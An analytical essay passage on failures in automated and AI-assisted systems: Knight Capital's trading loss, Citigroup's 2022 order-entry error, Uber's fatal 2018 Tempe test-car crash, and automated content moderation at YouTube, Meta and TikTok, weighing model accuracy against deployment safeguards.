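The $440 million is the loss from one event, but the formula needs an average over all of Knight's software releases, including the uneventful ones. If one release in a thousand went this badly wrong, the formula's other numbers would give an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $450,000 per release, and the failed release would still have cost $440 million. The loss is evidence that a failure happened on 1 August, but it is almost no guide to how often Knight's releases failed. A method that infers near-certain failure from one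 disaster would do the same for practically any firm that had one.

The $500 million is an assumption, labeled the "estimated maximum exposure". The formula requires the average loss when harm occurs, not the maximum, and it is unclear why the maximum would be $500 million for a firm that had just acquired $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If the assumed exposure is $1 billion, the failure rate drops to 0.49.

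The 0.9 is the level of automation, but the formula needs the propagation probability. Srivastava and Sah distinguish the two in their credit example, where an automation level of 0.9 goes with a propagation probability of 0.85. Using 0.85 for Knight gives a failure rate of 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. Keeping 0.9 and using the SEC's $460 million gives 1.02, which is also impossible.

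They go on to compare two ways in which Knight might have reduced its loss:

| Scenario | Failure rate | Propagation probability | Expected loss | Reduction from $440 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More oversight: kill switches that act within five minutes, human approval of unusual orders | 0.98 | 0.15 | $74 million | 83% |
| More testing: trial environments, gradual releases, a way to reverse them | 0.10 | 0.9 | $45 million | 90% |

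Testing does better, and Srivastava and Sah call the failure rate "the dominant risk factor" in this case. Yet they conclude that Knight should have put substantially more money into deployment controls and less into model accuracy. Their scenarios don't support this. The scenarios don't really support the opposite conclusion either, because the 0.15 and the 0.10 are both assumptions. Knight also had no model, so it had no spending on model accuracy to cut.

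Srivastava and Sah also argue from marginal returns. Reducing the propagation probability is worth the failure rate times the severity, or 0.98 × $500 million = $490 million per unit of probability. They find this figure impressive but do not give the matching figure for reducing the failure rate, which is 0.9 × $500 million = $450 million. The two differ by about 9%, entirely because of the dubious values 0.98 and 0.9. Where to spend money also depends on what each improvement costs. They suggest $1–5 million a year for oversight and give no cost for testing.

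The five-minute kill switch is modeled as preventing harm in 85% of failures, but it can't prevent losses in the first five minutes. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, each such failure would still have cost it about $51 million. The switch would help greatly, but mostly by making failures less severe.

The law required Knight to have limits that blocked orders, but the firm's $2 million limit did not block any. This is a better argument for controls at Knight than one based on this arithmetic.

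### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm made a far larger mistake, and the firm lost about a tenth as much. On 2 May 2022, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, traces the basket through the firm's systems:

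| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings stopped | 0 | $0 |
| The trading system refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained live until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

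The trader did check the order, using a field that normally showed the value of the basket. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. These applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The rest were soft warnings. The trader could select "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the list. One soft warning near the bottom concerned the total value of the basket. It should have been the most useful, but it also depended on the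 missing market data and reported only that the total "cannot be found". The failure of one data feed had disabled two checks that looked independent.

A final confirmation box did show the correct remaining total, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

The trading system then rejected seven orders, but only because some data was missing and some markets were closed for a holiday, which was more luck than design. The other 284 orders, worth $189 billion, went to an algorithm that sold shares in small portions over the day. During the selling, four automatic controls suspended most of the orders, for example when the system was sending them too fast. Another team, not the trader, could release suspended orders.

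The trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after selling began. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the algorithm. The suspensions helped limit the sales, as did the algorithm's slow pace, which gave someone time to notice. Knight's router was not paced this way. In Perrow's terms, the algorithm coupled the order to the market more loosely, although its designers presumably slowed it to get better prices rather than to guard against typing errors.

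The staff responsible for monitoring the trades did not catch the mistake. The trader found it by chance, while checking that a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff there were calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled and followed up four hours later.

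The incident cost Citigroup $48 million in trading losses. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. The German regulator BaFin announced a further €13 million fine in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), and Zawya's *Citigroup fined $14mln in Germany for regulatory lapses* connects that fine to the same incident.

Either a correct entry or a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the harm. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since May 2013, and the FCA found that it would have cancelled the whole order. Spending money on the block seems better here. A company can design a clearer order screen, but no amount of training will prevent traders from occasionally typing in the wrong field.

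### Hard limits and soft warnings

At order entry, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion and its soft warnings stopped nothing. This overstates the difference a little, since nobody knows how many smaller mistakes the warnings had helped traders catch on other days. But the warnings were predictably weak, because hundreds appeared at once and the same click dismissed trivial and disastrous ones alike.

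A limit also offers less protection if employees can easily lift it. In August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders to exchanges. The bank had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing orders when messages came too fast, but according to the SEC (2015), an employee lifted several of them. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. Goldman was luckier than Knight because the exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

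Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order when the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. This was sensible at the time, since a tight limit blocks legitimate trades when prices swing widely. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for the next two years, and on the day of the error the control suspended only eight orders.

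FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, recommends remedies for several of these weaknesses. Staff who release an order after a soft warning should record why, and a supervisor should review their reasons separately. Limits that are raised temporarily should return to their original value. If one source of market data fails, the control should be able to use another. FINRA reports that it still finds firms that set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order from their controls, as Knight did with orders for the opening auction.

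Even a well-maintained hard limit catches only the kind of error it measures. After the incident, Citigroup gave the desk a $4 billion limit on baskets, about 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. It also lowered the limit on single orders to $250 million and added one based on each stock's usual trading volume. All three limits detect orders that are too big. Knight's and Citigroup's mistakes were easy to detect automatically because they were enormous, but an order to sell $58 million of the wrong shares would probably have passed every block.

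## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: wrong predictions and emergency braking switched off

Uber's engineers restricted the emergency braking on their self-driving test cars because they worried that false alarms could make a car brake hard for a hazard that wasn't there. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

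The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Unlike the Therac-25, MCAS or Knight's router, this system relied partly on machine learning. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that most recorded AI incidents never get an official investigation, but this one did because it was a transport accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

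### Vehicle, other, bicycle

Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted where the object would go. It based this prediction on the object's previous positions and on a goal that it assigned to each type of object. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane.

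The car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was walking across its path from left to right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
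| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate her direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software combined them with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It had several seconds of data showing her steadily crossing the road, but never used the data together.

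The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber had not programmed it to consider crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators regularly met people crossing in the middle of a block, and the company used motorised dummies to train operators for this.

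At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

### A one-second pause before braking

Uber first told investigators that its system did not use emergency braking under computer control, in order "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The NTSB's final report gives a more complicated picture. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), or for braking that built up faster than a set rate. The software then did the following:

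1. It held back any braking for one second, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but the car did not alert her that it had begun.
2. If the hazard remained, the software worked out whether braking within Uber's limits could still avoid a collision. If so, it braked.
3. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

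In Tempe, the pause ended and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Removing only the pause, the best-known part of this design, would have helped little. Under Uber's limits on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Without those limits, the outcome could have been very different. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the pause began. On that road it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took hold. Immediate full braking might not quite have stopped the car in time, but Herzberg was nearly clear of its path. Macrae (2022), in *Learning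 from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet.

### How false alarms weakened the brakes

Uber told the NTSB that it added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of these collisions presumably had nothing to do with sudden braking, but they show that a car risks being hit from behind if it stops unexpectedly. Macrae also cites a press report that frequent braking and swerving gave one operator a mild concussion in late 2017.

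This complicates the choice between blaming the model and blaming the deployment. A perception system can report a hazard that isn't there or miss one that is. Uber's engineers restricted emergency braking to protect against false alarms, which weakened the check that would have limited the harm from a missed pedestrian. Inaccuracy therefore raised both the failure rate and the propagation probability. More accurate software would have made fewer mistakes and given the engineers less reason to restrict braking.

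But Uber didn't have to restrict braking at 45 mph to deal with false alarms. After the crash, it removed the pause before braking and limited its tests to 25 mph, a speed at which a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. Its software had improved by then, so this doesn't show that it could have safely removed the pause earlier at full speed, but it suggests that a company with unreliable perception software can drive more slowly instead of braking less.

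### The braking system that came with the car

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the Volvo's brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems.

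Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also rated the pedestrian feature only up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of the approach. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research in Britain, which recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

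Volvo's factory braking system was valuable partly because it had its own radar and camera, which made it independent of Uber's software. Uber's emergency braking used the same perception software that had failed to predict Herzberg's path, so it could not respond until that software detected the danger. With Volvo's system switched off, the operator was the only independent check left. Two checks at Citigroup similarly relied on one data feed, and both were disabled when it was missing.

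### One operator, seldom supervised

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the car's behaviour. Uber then gave operators a tablet that made note-taking easier, and cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. The second person had also helped to watch the road, and their presence, according to the NTSB, had reminded the first of her duties.

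The operator that evening, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity.

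An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet ahead under working streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking.

A camera in the car filmed Vasquez, so Uber could have found out that she was not watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who broke it, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

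The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. This may be too generous, since she was streaming a show at work, but Uber had good reason to expect lapses because people are generally poor at watching for rare failures. Uber relied on her to compensate for both its software's mistakes and the restrictions on braking, but made little effort to check that she was paying attention.

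### The official cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. It also cited insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

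This statement omits the software's wrong predictions, although the report describes them at length. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will fail, so the risk to the public depends on the safeguards around it. This argument is close to the deployment thesis, but it is about prototypes. A buyer of a finished self-driving car can reasonably expect it to recognise a person crossing the road.

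Uber changed both the software and the deployment before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the collision. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

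In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor's office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", KQED reports. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

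### Macrae's organisational reading

Macrae, who studies safety at Nottingham University Business School, traces the failures of both the software and the operator to the company. He analysed 48 investigation reports, company documents and press articles, and identified 24 patterns of risk. One is "vigilance dependencies", functions that are safe only if a person watches constantly. Another is "sensitivity smoothing", dampening a machine's response to hazards so that it behaves more smoothly.

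He connects these patterns to commercial pressure. Uber reportedly paid close attention to how many miles its cars drove themselves, a figure widely used to compare companies, and this reportedly influenced its decision to cut the crew to one. In November 2017 it reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and restricted emergency braking a few days later. Uber may have restricted braking for comfort as well as safety, though the two motives are hard to separate because false alarms also make a ride unpleasant. Worried staff could not halt testing. A few days before the crash, one manager recommended driving the cars no more than necessary.

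Macrae's best point is that a company's priorities can become part of its software. Uber overlooked warnings, and the car it built was also slow to respond to them. On this view, a more accurate model and a better deployment are not really alternatives, since the same managers decide how much to invest in each.

Macrae's evidence is weaker on which of the 24 patterns contributed to the crash in a way it depended on. The accounts of internal pressure come mostly from press reports, some of them contested, and he calls his framework provisional because it is based on a single case. A single-case study would also leave out any rival company that had the same targets but no fatal crash.

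### Why people named different causes

A correct prediction alone would have prevented Herzberg's death. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her. Uber was evaluating its own repair, but the result is plausible because the original software had detected her even earlier. It also seems Uber could have made the repair before the crash, since its operators had often encountered people crossing mid-block.

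A working check alone would probably have prevented the crash too. An attentive operator would have had time to brake, and the factory braking system avoided the collision in most of Volvo's simulations. Restoring the second crew member would have been less certain to help, because someone busy taking notes might also have missed the pedestrian.

The crash had several causes, each necessary for it to happen, and people focused on the one that suited their job. Prosecutors had to decide whether a particular person or company had committed a crime, and Vasquez had broken a clear rule about phones. An engineer fixing the car will look first at the discarded positions and the restricted brakes, which an engineer can change. The NTSB's job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign legal blame. It put the operator's inattention first in its statement of cause, but it addressed its recommendations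 to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle officials.

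## YouTube and Meta: removing posts with less human review

Social media companies make a trade-off similar to the one Uber's engineers made between false alarms and missed hazards. Removing posts more readily leaves fewer harmful ones up but takes down more that break no rules. The companies make so many of these decisions that they can estimate how often each kind of mistake happens, which nobody could do from a single crash.

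Normally, YouTube's machine-learning classifiers flagged videos that might break the rules and sent them to human reviewers, of whom it had roughly 10,000, according to Tubefilter (2020). In March 2020, as the pandemic emptied its offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of these videos might not violate its policies. Facebook and Twitter were also shifting work from reviewers to software, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that both companies also expected the software to perform less well for a while.

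### Twice the removals, four times the reversals

The second quarter of 2020 was YouTube's first full quarter under the new arrangement. The 2020 appeal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and Google (2022) gives figures for a quarter after reviewers had returned. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed |
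|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |

In the spring of 2020, creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, just under 3%, but won twice as often.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company expected this. With fewer reviewers, it could have removed only as many videos as they could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. It chose to "cast a wider net" instead. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also removed dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

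This is an imperfect natural experiment because YouTube took away the reviewers and broadened its criteria for removal at the same time, so the figures can't separate the two effects. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded. The first quarter already included some days under the new arrangement, and because creators have 30 days to appeal, some appeals concern removals from the previous quarter. But none of this seems likely to have doubled the success rate of appeals, and YouTube had predicted more mistakes.

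It also disclosed that in a normal quarter, reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged. Without the reviewers, many of those flags would lead to wrongful removals even if the classifier stayed the same, unless YouTube raised its standard for removal.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing more reviewers back. He said machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". YouTube now tells users that its automated systems usually flag content to a reviewer before anyone acts on it.

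### How a threshold works

A moderation classifier typically gives each post a score, which can be read as the estimated probability that the post breaks the rules. The company chooses a threshold and removes every post that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more posts that break the rules, but also more that don't.

Suppose people publish 1 million posts on a hypothetical platform, and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted posts. At a low threshold, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%. The low threshold therefore catches 9,000 violations, but the false alarms are:

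990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900 permitted posts

Permitted posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than half the posts removed break no rules.

The platform could also use both thresholds, automatically removing posts above the high one and sending those between the two to reviewers. The reviewers would receive 3,000 violations and 8,910 permitted posts. If they judged 90% of each group correctly, which real reviewers may not manage, they would remove 2,700 of the violations and keep 8,019 of the permitted posts.

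| Arrangement | Violations removed | Violations left up | Permitted posts removed | Posts to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, no review | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Low threshold, no review | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Both thresholds, review between them | 8,700 | 1,300 | 1,881 | 11,910 |

All three rows use the same classifier. If the reviewers in the last row are unavailable, the platform has to use one of the first two setups, and YouTube chose something like the second. A better classifier could replace the reviewers, but only if it caught 87% of violations while flagging just 0.19% of permitted posts, about a fifth of the rate at the low threshold.

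The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Write p for the probability that a post breaks the rules, M for the harm of leaving up a violation and W for the harm of removing a permitted post. Without reviewers, removing the post does less expected harm when:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (W + M)

If missing a post that breaks the rules is as bad as wrongly removing one that doesn't, the company should remove posts that are more likely than not to break the rules. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of breaking them. This is a reasonable defence of YouTube's lower standard for extremism and child safety. However, the calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and people disagree a good deal about how bad each mistake is.

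The threshold is part of the deployment if the model's output is the score, but part of the model if the output is the label "violation", because lowering the threshold then makes the output wrong more often. Treating the threshold as deployment design seems more useful, because a company can change it without changing the model.

### Why successful appeals understate mistakes

An appeal is a check that comes after a video has been removed, and it can restore the video only if the creator notices the removal, thinks the video is worth the trouble and persuades whoever reviews the appeal.

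In the spring of 2020, YouTube reversed 1.4% of its removals. The true share of mistakes was almost certainly higher, since creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They also had less reason to appeal than usual. Strikes can cost a creator their channel, and YouTube had decided not to issue them for videos it removed without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules. This was a sensible way to make mistakes less severe, but it probably also left more of them uncorrected.

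The 50% success rate also doesn't show that YouTube was wrong to take down half of all the videos it removed, or 5.7 million, because people with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal. The appeals put the error rate somewhere between 1.4% and perhaps 50%, a range too wide to be of much use.

The better method is to check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone complained. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this to estimate what it calls precision, the share of its removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff relabel each sampled post, and two people may check a post, with a third settling any disagreement. The estimate still relies on Meta's staff applying Meta's rules, and it covers most but not all of the company's enforcement.

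The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation and the number of decisions they reverse after complaints. Reversal counts exclude mistakes that nobody contested, so a platform whose complaints process discourages users could report few reversals. A low reversal rate is therefore reassuring only alongside an error rate measured on a sample of decisions.

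### Meta removes fewer posts

In January 2025 Meta decided to use its moderation software less because it had been removing too much, the reverse of YouTube's change in 2020. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its response to large spam attacks. Meta said it would keep searching automatically for illegal and severe violations, rely more on users' reports for less severe ones, and require more confidence before its systems removed a post.

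By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes, such as wrongful removals, by more than 75% in the United States, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Much of this drop probably came from removing fewer posts. In the first quarter, Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and 5.1 million posts for bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

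A company can make far fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if its accuracy barely improves. If it goes from removing 100 posts and getting 15 wrong to removing 50 and getting 5 wrong, its mistakes fall by two-thirds, but the share of removals that are correct rises only from 85% to 90%.

Meta first published worldwide precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which reported precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). At Meta's scale, an error rate of about a tenth still means more than half a million false positives a day. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported upwards of 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, as quoted by Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in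 policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug later in 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

### Harmful posts that stay up

The harm from removing fewer posts is harder to see. Meta tracks it through prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules. During 2025, prevalence stayed about the same in most categories but rose in a few, including bullying on Facebook, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label its samples.

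These figures are less convincing because Meta changed its rules at the same time. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objects that the January changes affected how Meta assesses hate speech, so Meta's reports probably do not reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a company permits a kind of insult, it no longer counts that insult as a violation, and reported prevalence can stay flat while users see more of it. The objection is sound, although it does not show that harm increased.

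Waiting for a reviewer can also do harm, because people can watch a harmful video while it sits in a queue. Mohan defended YouTube's automation on these grounds. MyJoyOnline reports that of the roughly 11 million videos YouTube removed in the spring of 2020, more than half had no views and more than 80% had fewer than ten. The figures don't show how many views the videos would have had if they had waited for review, and they mix harmful videos with harmless ones. Still, if a harmful video spreads within an hour, a review that takes a day does little to protect viewers.

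In March 2020 YouTube also said it might keep unreviewed videos out of search results, the homepage and recommendations, which is less drastic than removing them. A harmful video then reaches fewer people while it awaits review, and a harmless one stays available to anyone with the link. A creator who depends on recommendations could still lose much of their audience.

A better model can also reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, which moving a threshold cannot do. Meta reports that views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of all views to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026, after it used large language models to find violations its older systems missed. Overall precision did not fall. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and about a half on Instagram. Meta blamed the rise on real-world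 events, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Banned accounts and automated appeals

Losing an account is usually much worse than losing a post. In 2025 thousands of people said that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual abuse violations, and some lost family photos or businesses, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, a summary of BBC reporting. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. Meta also removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children, and some people it banned correctly will have complained, so the error rate can't be worked out from the number of complaints.

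A BBC report quoted by Slashdot shows how appeals can fail. One man appealed his Instagram ban for a month, and the BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed his case and decided against him. Instagram later restored his account and apologised, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about it. None of the banned users in the report ever learned which post had supposedly broken the rules, which made it difficult to contest the decision.

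Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on AI. Language models have since taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta aims for 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Meta says that in tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

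If so, replacing a reviewer with a model could improve the average decision. However, Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complained to the Guardian that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and that mistakes have become harder to fix because some teams have only half their former staff. Both accounts could be true, since the average decision can improve while decisions in some languages get worse. Neither side is impartial, because the employees' jobs are at risk and Meta is judging its own product.

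A model that classifies posts accurately on its own may still be a poor check on another model. If the two learned from similar examples, they may misclassify the same joke or slang. A test that compares one model with a human reviewer, one decision at a time, would not show that the two models make the same mistakes.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that seems to conflict with this promise. Camille Hanson, who teaches English with her husband, had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the couple's accounts for deletion in March 2026 over alleged fraud, and a week later an automated process rejected her appeal and told her she could not request another review. Meta replied that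 its older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about, including hers. The new models may therefore not have caused the original mistakes, but Meta's reply does not explain why her appeal failed.

Another of the five belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have flagged it correctly and Meta still banned the wrong person. A more accurate classifier would not have helped in that case. She needed someone to find out who controlled the accounts, and nothing she tried worked until the newspaper intervened.

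Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel the company set up to review its moderation, took its first case about a banned account in 2026. It upheld the ban because the user had made severe threats against a journalist, but it had concerns about due process, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often cannot appeal or that they find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

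### Mass reporting on TikTok

Relying more on users' reports, as Meta now does for milder violations, carries a different risk, because users can coordinate their reports to get posts removed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes how right-wing trolls on TikTok organised to report posts by influencers from minority groups. Social media sites sometimes remove a post automatically once enough users have flagged it, even if it breaks no rule. Even when an appeal cleared the video, the creator could face harsher penalties later, because penalties increased with the number of times users had flagged their posts.

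The software could count the reports correctly and still remove a harmless video, because the rule treated a large number of reports as proof of a violation. As with Leveson's chemical reactor, every part could work as specified and the system could still cause harm. A better classifier would help only if TikTok consulted it before acting on the reports. A human reviewer could check the video at that point instead, and ignoring reports rejected on appeal would also help.

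### Better classifiers or more reviewers

Most of the videos YouTube wrongly removed in 2020 would have stayed up if the classifier had scored them correctly, or if a competent reviewer had checked them. But the rise in mistakes came from the change in deployment, since YouTube gave no sign that its classifiers had become worse.

Neither remedy was readily available that spring, because YouTube had no classifier as precise as its reviewers and had sent many of them home. It could have immediately raised the threshold for removing videos, but that would have left more harmful videos up. The Therac-25 case differs in this respect, because the missing interlock would have prevented overdoses with little harm to other patients.

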